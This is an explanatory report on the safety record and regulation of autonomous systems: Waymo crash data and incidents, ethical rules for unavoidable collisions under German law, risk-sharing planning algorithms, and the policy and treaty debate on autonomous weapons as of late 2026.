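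Waymo's crashes injure fewer people partly because its cars often drive empty. Of the 64 Waymo crashes the IIHS counted, 31 involved an empty car, and 81% of those caused only property damage, compared with 55% of the crashes with occupied cars. Empty cars can't explain most of the difference, because Waymo's advantage is just as large for airbag deployments, which happen whether or not anyone is in the car.

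Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) objects that the average human driver is too easy to beat. Teoh and colleagues also point out that the human figures include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, and that a lower crash rate alone does not make the cars safe. The average driver is the right comparison for judging whether replacing ordinary traffic with Waymos would prevent injuries, but not whether the cars are as careful as they could be. Nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so their crash rate is hard to estimate. Waymo does cite a comparison with human drivers in recent car models, from an insurance study it worked on with the reinsurer Swiss Re. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims.

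These findings apply only to Waymo, because no other company publishes enough data on its mileage. IIHS President David Harkey called the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The institute wants the government to require every operator to report its miles.

### Why deaths are still too few to compare

Fatal crashes are rare even among human drivers. In the IIHS data, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. Waymo's figures include about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, so between zero and about three were fatal.

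Whether Waymo's record is clearly better than that of human drivers depends on the exact number of fatal crashes. If its cars were only as safe as human drivers, they would have at most one fatal crash about 2% of the time by chance, and at most three about 15% of the time. The expected figure of six is probably too high, because Waymo drives mostly on slower streets, where fewer people die. Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a significant result, and it doesn't publish a separate figure for deaths. The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely but doesn't show how large it is.

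### A child in Santa Monica and a death in Dallas

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo struck a 9-year-old who ran across a street from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) reports that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before it hit the child, who had minor injuries. The company's model predicted that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

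That comparison begins when the child came into view, so it takes the car's speed up to that point as given. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation and noted that it was drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A careful driver might have been going slower than 17 mph on such a street. The car braked quickly, but its planner may have given too little weight to the chance that a child would appear.

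*Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (Alvarez, 2026) describes the August 7 crash. Just after 11:30 p.m., a man was crossing Maple Avenue outside a crosswalk. An empty Waymo travelling at 24 mph detected him about 150 feet (46 metres) ahead as he stepped into the road on the opposite side. It began to slow in case he crossed into its lane. An SUV going the other way at about 35 mph, in a 30 mph zone, hit the man from behind and threw him about 30 feet (9 metres) into the Waymo's lane. He struck the left rear side of the Waymo, which had slowed to about 5 mph, and later died in hospital.

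The Waymo stopped at once and stayed where it was, as did the SUV driver. Police said that nobody was at fault. The Waymo's speeds and distances come from the company, but FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo* reports the same order of impacts, citing police. The crash began much like the one in San Francisco, with a human driver throwing a pedestrian towards a driverless car, but the Waymo had already slowed in anticipation of what the man might do, and it did not move again after stopping.

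### The ban on California's freeways

Three months later California stopped Waymo's cars from using its freeways. The order took effect on November 11, 2026, and the DMV made it public on November 17. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that three Waymos had driven into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame the week before. Another had apparently tried to get past a traffic break, in which highway patrol cars slow the traffic behind them. Waymos had also entered construction zones on May 18, which led to restrictions, and in June the company recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis to fix the problem. The DMV concluded that the fix had not worked and that the cars were an "imminent hazard to public safety".

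Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, quotes Waymo's reply that the incidents at the construction site had caused no collisions or injuries. That is true, but crash rates leave out incidents without a crash, and road workers would be the first victims if such a car failed to stop. Waymo's published comparison covers only ordinary streets, because the company doesn't yet have enough freeway miles for a separate freeway comparison. Its low injury rates therefore can't be used to defend Waymo's freeway driving.

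The order applies only to California, but Waymo also took its cars off freeways everywhere else. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time in 2026 the company had halted freeway rides in California. Waymo's cars could still use ordinary streets. The DMV said the restriction would stay until Waymo showed that its corrections worked.

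### Who permits the cars, who can stop them and who pays

No federal agency in the United States approves driving software before it goes on the road. NHTSA sets standards for vehicles, investigates defects and can order recalls, and since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes that involve automated driving. Hospitals have no similar duty to report when a sepsis alarm fails. The NTSB investigates crashes but can only make recommendations.

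States decide whether the cars may operate. In California a company needs a permit from the DMV to test or deploy them and another from the Public Utilities Commission to carry paying passengers. The DMV can suspend or restrict its permit at short notice, and has done so with both Cruise and Waymo. Arizona had no safety review for test cars at the time of the Tempe crash, and more than a year later the NTSB criticised the state for still not having one.

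Nobody can overrule a driverless car in the last second before a crash. Waymo's remote staff can respond to a car's requests for information about a confusing scene, but the car drives itself. Real control lies with the engineers who choose its rules beforehand and the officials who can take it off the road afterwards.

Victims in the United States rely mainly on ordinary liability law. They can sue the company that runs the car for negligence or argue that its software was a defective product. This is simpler with robotaxis than with private cars, because one company usually runs the fleet and is responsible for the software. Uber settled with Herzberg's family within days, and Cruise reportedly paid the woman in San Francisco between $8 million and $12 million. California requires companies to have at least $5 million in insurance or equivalent funds before they can operate there.

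Under a 2018 British law, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer has to compensate the victim, who doesn't have to prove which part of the software was at fault. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

Prosecutors have held individuals criminally responsible more readily than companies. They found no basis for charging Uber over Herzberg's death but charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She had failed at her job, but Uber had chosen the braking rule, removed the second operator and rarely checked whether the remaining one was watching the road.

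## Rules for collisions that cannot be avoided

When every path a driverless car could take risks hitting someone, the penalties its software assigns to each path determine who is put in danger. Engineers chose those penalties long before anyone knew who would be on the road. Germany took the lead in writing rules for such cases, but its experts could not agree on whether a car may hit one person to save several.

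### The dilemma and why engineers call it rare

In 1915 the German jurist Josef Kohler imagined a driver who can no longer stop in time but can still steer, with people ahead, to the left and to the right. He argued that a court should certainly not punish the driver for killing whoever the car hits. The better-known version is the trolley problem, which grew out of a 1967 article by the British philosopher Philippa Foot. A runaway tram is heading for five men, and its driver can steer it onto a track where it will kill one.

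In *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Kirchmair (2023) warns against treating these cases as advice to programmers. Kohler was judging one person's act after the event. Foot and the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson wanted to explain why most people approve of diverting the tram but not of pushing a man off a bridge to stop it, although each act kills one person and saves five.

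Several philosophers also doubt that such collisions happen often enough to matter. Krügel (2024), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, summarises their reasons. Johannes Himmelreich argues that the dilemma requires both a crash that the car can't avoid and enough control to choose whom to hit, but a car with that much control can usually avoid the crash. Rebecca Davnall argues that emergency braking is always the best response because of how cars handle. A tyre has limited grip, so a car that swerves hard has less left for braking. Engineers accordingly put most of their effort into preventing collisions. But with enough cars on the road, even very rare dilemmas will sometimes occur, and the software will have to respond in some way.

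### What people told researchers they wanted

In 2016 Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan published six online surveys in *Science* about a driverless car that must either kill pedestrians who suddenly enter its path or swerve and kill its passengers. The number of pedestrians varied from 1 to 100. According to Krügel, participants thought it more moral to sacrifice the passengers when this would save more pedestrians, and they still thought so, though less strongly, when they imagined themselves or a relative in the car. But they were much less willing to buy a car that might sacrifice them, and preferred one that would protect its passengers at all costs.

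The researchers called this a social dilemma because people want others to use cars that they would not buy themselves. Answers about imaginary cars are weak evidence of what people will buy. Still, the result gives manufacturers a commercial reason to favour passengers over people outside the car, who have no say in the purchase.

The Moral Machine experiment, which Edmond Awad and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2018, was far larger. Visitors to a website saw pictures of a driverless car about to crash and chose between two outcomes. Each visitor judged 13 scenarios at a time and could come back for more. The software varied nine factors, such as the number of victims, their age and sex, and whether they were passengers or pedestrians. The researchers collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. (The number of participants was much smaller, a little over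 two million.)

The strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Countries fell into three groups. The preference for the young was strongest in a "Southern" group, mainly in Central and South America, weaker in a "Western" group, and weakest in an "Eastern" group of Confucian and Islamic countries. The researchers concluded that countries within a group might agree on common rules more easily than countries in different groups.

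The experiment's sample was large but not necessarily representative, since visitors chose to take part. A bigger problem is that every scenario had exactly two outcomes, both certain, and participants could not ask for a car that ignores personal features. Kirchmair reports that the preference for saving more people persists when participants are also offered the option of treating both groups equally, which makes it the experiment's most robust finding.

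Even a well-measured preference may be a bad rule. Krügel cites the objections that a majority's preferences can be racist and that a survey collects choices without the arguments for them. Bonnefon has since explained that the team included personal features to show how dangerous it would be to rely on lay intuitions alone. When Krügel's own surveys added probabilities to the dilemmas, participants weighed both how likely a collision was and how severe it would be. They were also willing to pay for a car that reliably detects that it has hit someone, which the Cruise car in San Francisco failed to do.

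### The German Ethics Commission

In 2016 the German transport minister appointed 14 experts, led by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio, to an ethics commission. They included lawyers, philosophers, a Catholic bishop and executives of Daimler and Volkswagen. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) published 20 rules the following June. Under the rules, manufacturers should first design cars so that dilemmas don't arise, for example by making them drive defensively. If harm is unavoidable, protecting human life comes before protecting animals and property. The Commission knew that following this rule could still injure people, for example if damage to a road tanker caused an oil spill. It kept the rule because cars could follow it and it would work in most cases.

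Rule 9 strictly prohibits any distinction by personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution, which conflicts with one of the main preferences found by the Moral Machine. It also prohibits "offsetting" victims against one another, but adds that general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable". People who take part in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who don't.

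The Commission had difficulty reconciling these statements. Its explanation started from a 2006 judgment in which the Federal Constitutional Court overturned a law allowing the air force to shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court held that the state would be using innocent passengers as mere instruments to save others.

The Commission then gave a reason why cars might be different. Suppose that 100 times a year, a car must hit either three people ahead of it or one person to the side. Always carrying on would kill 300 people a year, and always swerving would kill 100. If people are equally likely to end up in any of these positions, a rule to swerve would cut everyone's risk by two thirds, so everyone has a reason to want it beforehand. The Commission compared this with compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

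This argument works only if the rule lowers everyone's risk equally, and in practice it probably wouldn't. Most of the 100 deaths would be among people who usually walk alone, and they would have survived if the car had stayed on course. People who travel in groups would get most of the benefit.

The Commission declined to conclude that a car may sacrifice one person to save several. But it allowed that the answer might differ when several lives are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many to save. It said it had not reached consensus on this point and asked for further study.

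In one of the Commission's examples, a car on a mountain road comes upon children playing and can avoid them only by driving off a cliff. The Commission held that nobody has a duty to die for others, so the passenger's protection does not automatically come second. But the passenger may not sacrifice uninvolved people, and the rules do not specify whether children playing on a road count as uninvolved.

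### The 2021 German Act

Germany's Act on Autonomous Driving entered into force in July 2021. Section 1e requires every such car to have an accident-avoidance system that meets three conditions:

- It is designed to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, it takes their importance into account and gives human life the highest priority.
- If harm to human life is unavoidable whichever way the car goes, it does not weight people by personal characteristics.

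A decree of June 2022 added a rule that if a car can save its occupants only by endangering other people's lives, it must not give those people less protection than the occupants. Lawyers call this the "Mercedes rule" because it followed a Mercedes manager's remarks about putting occupants first.

The legislature left out the Commission's ban on offsetting victims, but it did not require cars to save as many people as possible. One manufacturer could therefore argue that a car should hit one person instead of three because it has to reduce harm, and another could argue that the constitution forbids this. Kirchmair objects that programmers need numbers and that such general wording leaves manufacturers a lot of freedom. Lütge, who had been a member of the Commission, also concludes with Kriebitz and Max in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (2022) that the Act handles unavoidable accidents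 poorly.

The Act also requires a human supervisor who can switch the car off remotely and approve certain manoeuvres, but the supervisor would be too slow to resolve such a dilemma.

### How criminal law bears on the programmer

German criminal law explains much of the legislature's caution. Under section 34 of the Criminal Code, necessity justifies an act only if the interest it protects substantially outweighs the one it harms. Most German lawyers hold that no number of lives outweighs a single life. A driver who swerves onto the pavement and kills one person to save three therefore acts unlawfully, as does a doctor who disconnects one patient's ventilator to save another.

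An unlawful act doesn't always lead to punishment. Section 35 excuses people who kill to save themselves, a relative or someone close to them. Most scholars would also excuse a person who kills a few strangers to save many, though the courts have never expressly recognised that excuse. A programmer probably can't rely on either, because both are meant for people under acute pressure and the programmer works in safety, months or years before the crash. On this view, someone who programs a car to steer towards the smaller group could face a homicide charge.

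Other lawyers reply that the comparison with a driver is misleading. A driver can simply leave the steering wheel alone, but a programmer has to write an instruction even for carrying straight on. When the programmer writes it, there is also no one yet standing safely on the pavement whom the programmer could be said to attack. If the software lowers the risk to everyone, its remaining dangers could count as a permitted risk, like the dangers of allowing cars on the road at all. The Commission took a similar view of manufacturers, comparing such systems to airbags. A death caused by an airbag is still a wrong, but the manufacturer isn't liable if it did everything it reasonably could to prevent it.

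Austrian lawyers are divided too. Iris Eisenberger argues that programming a car to kill the smallest number of people would violate human dignity and the right to life. Others, writing about hijacked aircraft, accept that the state may weigh lives in an emergency. Kirchmair takes the second view and applies it to cars. Germany's prohibition rests on the dignity clause in its constitution, but the right to life in Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds Austria as well, does not rule out saving the greater number. Kirchmair thinks a state's duty to protect life might even require it.

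### Sharing out risk on every trip

Instead of asking whom a car should hit, some engineers want to ask how much risk each person should bear on every trip, not only in emergencies. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that does this. For each possible path, the planner estimates the probability that the car will collide with each road user and the harm that would follow, then multiplies the two to get that person's risk. Harm is the estimated probability that the collision would cause a serious injury. It depends on the masses and speeds, the angle of impact, and whether a vehicle protects the person, but not on age or sex.

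The planner first discards paths whose risk exceeds a maximum, unless no others are left. It then adds a risk cost to the usual costs of delay and discomfort. In its final form, which Geisslinger (2024), in *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles*, sets out, the risk cost for n road users is:

J = w₁·B + w₂·E + w₃·M − w₁·R ÷ n

| Term | Principle | What it measures |
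| --- | --- | --- |
| B | Total risk | everyone's risks added up and divided by n |
| E | Equality | the average difference in risk between two road users |
| M | Worst-off | the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, adjusted to the scale of the other terms |
| R | Responsibility | each person's risk times that person's responsibility for it, from 0 to just under 1, added up |

The w's are weights. The last term makes the planner count less of a person's risk if that person caused it, for example by breaking a traffic rule. If someone has a responsibility of 0.5, their risk counts half as much in the total.

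Suppose that a car is passing between a truck on its left and a cyclist on its right. A collision with the truck would cause the car's passenger a harm of 0.2, and a collision with the car would cause the cyclist a harm of 0.5. The truck driver's risk is negligible. The probabilities below are invented:

| Per million passes | Near the cyclist | In the middle | Near the truck |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
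| Collisions with the truck | 10 | 20 | 55 |
| Collisions with the cyclist | 60 | 24 | 18 |
| Risk to the passenger | 2 | 4 | 11 |
| Risk to the cyclist | 30 | 12 | 9 |
| Average risk (B) | 16 | 8 | 10 |
| Difference in risk (E) | 28 | 8 | 2 |
| Cost with equal weights | 14.7 | 5.3 | 4.0 |
| Cost with survey weights | 11.8 | 5.2 | 5.5 |

A car that protected only its passenger would drive near the cyclist. With equal weights for the three principles, the planner moves the car towards the truck, but with weights of 0.53, 0.12 and 0.35 it keeps the car in the middle. The term for the worst-off person doesn't affect the choice, because the worst possible injury is the same in all three positions. That term would matter if the car could slow down.

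The second set of weights comes from an online survey by Geisslinger, in which people chose between distributions of risk. After Geisslinger removed those who answered too quickly, 247 participants remained, about 80% of them men and most of them German. This sample does not represent the public well, although Geisslinger and colleagues say public consensus should set the weights.

### What the simulations found

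Geisslinger tested the planner with these weights in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, many of them deliberately dangerous. For comparison, other versions minimised only the total risk or only the risk to the car itself, and one had no risk term. The table adds up the harm from all the simulated collisions:

| | All three principles | Total risk only | Car's own risk only | No risk term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
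| The car | 9.48 | 9.32 | 8.97 | 12.30 |
| Everyone else | 5.73 | 5.58 | 6.57 | 16.38 |
| of whom pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable users | 1.50 | 1.58 | 3.41 | 7.75 |
| Total | 15.21 | 14.90 | 15.54 | 28.68 |

Including risk in any of these ways cut total harm by almost half. The combined planner more than halved the harm to vulnerable road users compared with the version that protected only the car, while slightly increasing harm to the car. But minimising total risk did about as well as the combined planner, so the equality and worst-off principles added little here. The equality principle alone led to the least harm to vulnerable users (0.89) but a total harm of 20.24. The worst-off principle alone was nearly as bad as having no risk term.

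The benefit to vulnerable road users is also uncertain. In the 2022 simulations, which used equal weights, vulnerable users suffered about as much harm under the combined planner as under the one that protected only the car. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of accidents. The other road users in these simulations followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, so neither study could test the responsibility term.

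Geisslinger also found that the planners' paths looked almost the same in any single scenario. So if a company's cars favoured their passengers, investigators would be unlikely to notice it from one crash and would need data from the whole fleet.

The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2023), where the team worked, announced plans to test the software on the road in its research vehicle EDGAR. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses the total-risk, equality and worst-off principles, but not the responsibility principle, to train a driving program.

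### When the formula meets the dilemma

Sharing out risk does not remove the original dilemma. Suppose a car is certain to hit either three pedestrians ahead or one to the side, with a harm of 0.5 to each person it hits. Counting only the four pedestrians, the average risk is 0.375 if the car carries on and 0.125 if it swerves. The equality and worst-off terms are the same either way, so the planner swerves and hits the one person. This may be the kind of general programming to reduce injuries that the Commission thought justifiable, but it is hard to distinguish from the offsetting that the Commission prohibited.

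The responsibility term can reverse the result. If the three pedestrians are crossing illegally and the software sets their responsibility above two thirds, their combined risk counts for less than the one bystander's, and the car drives into the three. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the choice of responsibility values to future research. They also acknowledge that a car can't tell a careless pedestrian from one who is fleeing danger.

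Children are a particular difficulty because a child who runs into the road is breaking a traffic rule. German civil law does not hold children under ten responsible for accidents with cars, so it would be odd for a car to count their lives for less for breaking that rule. But to exempt them, the software would have to consider their age, which the Act prohibits once harm to human life is unavoidable. Before that point, a car may slow down because children are nearby.

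## Autonomous weapons: what exists, what is disputed and what states have agreed

Unlike a driverless car, a weapon that hits someone may have worked as intended, so arguments about autonomous weapons centre on who chooses the target. Governments have no common definition of these weapons. The United States uses the definition in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09.

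### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, even if a supervisor can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is not. Applied to some typical weapons, the definitions give these results:

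| Weapon | What a person decides | US category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missile fired at a tank that the crew has picked out | the target | semi-autonomous |
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles by itself | when to switch it on and off | autonomous, with a supervisor |
| Drone that searches an area for any tank of a certain model | the area, the time and the model | autonomous |
| Landmine | where to lay it | outside the directive |

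Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous can depend on how soldiers use it. Some missiles start looking for a target only after launch. The US Defense Department treats them as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that the missile will find only the intended target. If a crew fired the same missile into an area full of other vehicles, the missile would in effect select its own target.

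Many writers reserve the term for weapons that nobody supervises. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) uses it this way when it describes such weapons as not yet in widespread development. For decades, navies have had weapons that meet the directive's wider definition.

### Defences that fire on their own

The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has carried on its ships since 1980. Its range is about 1.5 kilometres, which a missile flying just below the speed of sound covers in around five seconds. No sailor could find the missile, judge it and approve a shot in that time. In automatic mode, the gun's computer searches for approaching objects, checks whether their speed and course fit an attack on the ship, and fires at those that do, at up to 75 rounds a second. The crew decide when to use this mode and can stop it.

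The Department of Defense exempts some defensive autonomous weapons from the special approval it requires for others. The exempt weapons protect crewed ships, vehicles and bases against very fast or very numerous attacks. An operator must supervise them, and they may target only equipment, which can include an aircraft with people in it.

These defences have made deadly mistakes. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The software had misidentified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the crew, who had about a minute to decide, accepted the identification and fired. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that Patriot operations had been largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. As in the Uber crash in Tempe, a supervisor was present but did not prevent the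 error.

Some weapons also attack without human supervision. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, circles over an area, detects enemy radar transmitters and dives at them. It has caused much less dispute than weapons meant to find people, partly because a military radar can be identified by its signal.

### Weapons that pick out people

A missile heading for a ship is almost certainly an attack, but a person with a rifle may be a soldier, a police officer or a farmer. The law of war also protects soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, so a weapon that selects people as targets has to classify them by what they are doing as well as by what they look like, while the enemy tries to deceive it.

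When civilians far outnumber fighters, even fairly accurate software can pick out more civilians than fighters, just as most sepsis alarms are false because few patients have sepsis. Suppose that a town has 1,000 people, 20 of them fighters, and that a drone's software recognises 95% of the fighters but mistakes 5% of the civilians for fighters. It would pick out 19 fighters and 49 civilians, so only 28% of the people it picked out would be legitimate targets. To raise that to half, it could mistake no more than about 2% of the civilians for fighters.

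There is little firm evidence about the use of such weapons. In the best-known case, a UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces allied with Libya's Tripoli government had attacked retreating fighters the year before with weapons that included the Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone. According to the panel, the drones' programming let them attack without a data link to an operator. But the panel did not establish that a drone had killed anyone in this mode, and the manufacturer said an operator must always approve an attack.

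By November 2026, activists quoted in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) said that drones able to strike independently had been used in a few conflicts, though not widely. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) mentions alarm over Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. In Ukraine, where both armies jam radio links, some drones can follow a target on their own once the pilot has locked on to it, which makes them semi-autonomous under the American definition. Investigators can rarely tell from wreckage whether a pilot or the software chose the target, because the same drone may work either way.

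Software can also help choose human targets without firing anything. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing six intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had listed up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the person was male. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and called the system a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers' account is right, Lavender was not an autonomous weapon by any common definition, because a person approved each attack. But someone who approves a name in 20 seconds has little more control over the decision than a bystander who presses the button on a public defibrillator when prompted.

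### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

American policy does not ban autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase dates from 2012, and according to CNAS (2023), an American defence think tank, it has been central to the US position at the United Nations.

In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government explained that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and can vary with the weapon and the situation. A person doesn't have to control the weapon by hand, but must decide how, when, where and why to use it, with due care and within the law of war. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the department for leaving the wording ambiguous when it revised the directive. The criticism is fair. A commander who sends out a drone to hunt tanks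 over a wide area for twelve hours has made all four decisions, and the phrase gives an official no basis for ruling that twelve hours is too long.

Unless a weapon is exempt, the directive requires three senior officials to approve it before formal development and three to approve it again before troops receive it. Among other things, they check that the weapon can complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and that it will otherwise stop the attack or request an operator's input. They also check that engineers can quickly reprogram it if it behaves in unintended ways, and that lawyers have reviewed it.

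The department also defines minimising failures as reducing attacks on unintended targets to an "acceptable" level while the weapon still achieves its mission, so a weapon that never fires would not qualify. The directive lets officials decide what level is acceptable.

It is hard to judge how well the approval process works. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet needed to go through it. Either no proposed weapon had met the criteria, or the department had waived the review, which the deputy secretary may do for urgent military need. Congress has since required notification of such waivers and, until 2029, a yearly report on the autonomous weapons that the department approves and deploys. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic points out that the directive binds only the Department of Defense. It does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones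 abroad, or the police and border forces.

### American policy in 2026

The Trump administration has set out to speed up military use of AI. On January 9, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. On June 5, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The deadline passed in early September, but as of early December the department does not appear to have published a new version.

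Some in Congress want to write the existing rules into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on June 10. The bill would require that operators be able to supervise autonomous weapons and intervene, and that the weapons record how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses, much as car companies report crashes to the federal regulator. AI would be forbidden to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. The bill also urges the military to make full use of autonomous weapons. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon's discretion.

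Target records could settle cases like the one in Libya, at least for American weapons. But the rules depend on testing, and Liang reports that the administration had asked to cut the budget of the Pentagon's operational testing office by two thirds. The military is also planning a new command for autonomous warfare, due to start operating by October 2027. Vincent (2026) reports the plans in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, two months after Hegseth proposed the command.

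The AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance or in fully autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that such weapons might prove critical to national defence but that current models were not reliable enough for them. On February 27 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth then had the company designated a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another designation, made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence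 its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. There is no public evidence that the Pentagon uses Claude, or any comparable model, inside an autonomous weapon.

The June memorandum also requires agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies, one of which bars suppliers from being able to disable an AI system the military depends on. Nguyen and Horowitz note in an assessment for the Council on Foreign Relations that many people see this as a response to the dispute.

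### The Red Cross proposal

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, proposed binding international rules on autonomous weapons in 2021. It defines these weapons much as the United States does, but emphasises that the user chooses only a general target profile, such as a certain heat signature or shape, and does not choose the specific target or know exactly when and where the weapon will strike.

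The ICRC wants to ban two kinds of autonomous weapon. The first is any weapon whose effects its users cannot sufficiently understand and predict, which could include one that goes on learning after its release. The second is any weapon designed or used to attack people. For all others the ICRC proposes limits:

- Targets should be things that are military by nature, such as a tank or a missile.
- Users should limit how long the weapon operates, over what area and on what scale.
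- Users should not activate it where civilians are present.
- A person should supervise it and be able to step in and switch it off in time.

A Phalanx on a warship at sea would probably satisfy all of these, while a drone that hunts for fighters in a town would not. The ban on attacking people is much easier to apply than the American standard because it needs no judgment about what is "appropriate". But the ban would exclude a future weapon that told fighters from civilians better than soldiers do. The ICRC accepts this, partly because it considers it morally wrong for a machine to decide to kill a person.

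### The Geneva conference of November 2026

States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Before the treaty's review conference in November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations. In *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, Løvold (2026) reports that the seven wanted a draft treaty text in 2027, while the Peruvian diplomat in charge of this part of the conference suggested 2028.

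On October 29, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on autonomous weapons. Fewer wanted binding rules. Reuters put the number at about 100, and the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 halfway through the conference (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). About 30 countries have called for an outright ban.

The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, and Russian objections over procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. The talks ended early on November 21 with an agreement to work on "the elaboration of an international instrument" over the next two years. The agreement leaves open whether the instrument will be legally binding. In AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". He said the coming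 work should establish which weapons international law forbids and which it allows under regulation, a division that resembles the ICRC's.

Supporters of binding rules doubt that such weapons can reliably tell soldiers from civilians, or weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military gain, as the law of war requires. They also ask who would answer for an unlawful killing. They want to act before the weapons become common, because armies rarely give up a weapon they depend on. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

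The American government argues that automated targeting can strike more accurately and so harm fewer civilians. That is plausible, but a semi-autonomous missile is also accurate, and a person chooses its target. Nobody has published data on autonomous weapons like the data researchers use to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. Speed and resistance to jamming are stronger military arguments. A drone that needs a pilot's approval cannot attack once it loses its radio link. American officials have also said that they may have to build such weapons if their rivals do. A treaty would not easily reassure them, because inspectors can count missiles but would struggle to check what software a drone will run in wartime.

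Some observers and former military officials want states to consider a process outside the convention, where no single country could block the outcome. States took that route in 1997 to ban anti-personnel mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way might discourage other countries from buying them, but it would not bind the armies most likely to use them.

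## How each system came to be accepted, and what surveys show

Governments have argued about autonomous weapons since 2014, while most of the civilian systems went into use with little public debate. The table compares them.

| System | Who may be harmed | Did they agree? | Who can override it | How it was tested | Who approved it | Who answers for errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
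| Implanted defibrillator | the patient | yes, before the operation | nobody during a shock; a doctor can reprogram it or switch it off | randomised trials | device regulators | manufacturer, doctor or hospital |
| Organ scores | patients lower on the list | no | surgeons, by declining an offer | simulations, then before-and-after comparisons | OPTN (US), NHSBT (UK) | the same bodies |
| Sepsis alarm | patients it misses | no | nurses and doctors, but only when it sounds | accuracy studies; one large randomised trial of a simple rule | each hospital | the hospital and its staff |
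| 999 script | callers it ranks too low | no | clinicians | comparisons with what later happened to callers | NHS England | the ambulance service and NHS England |
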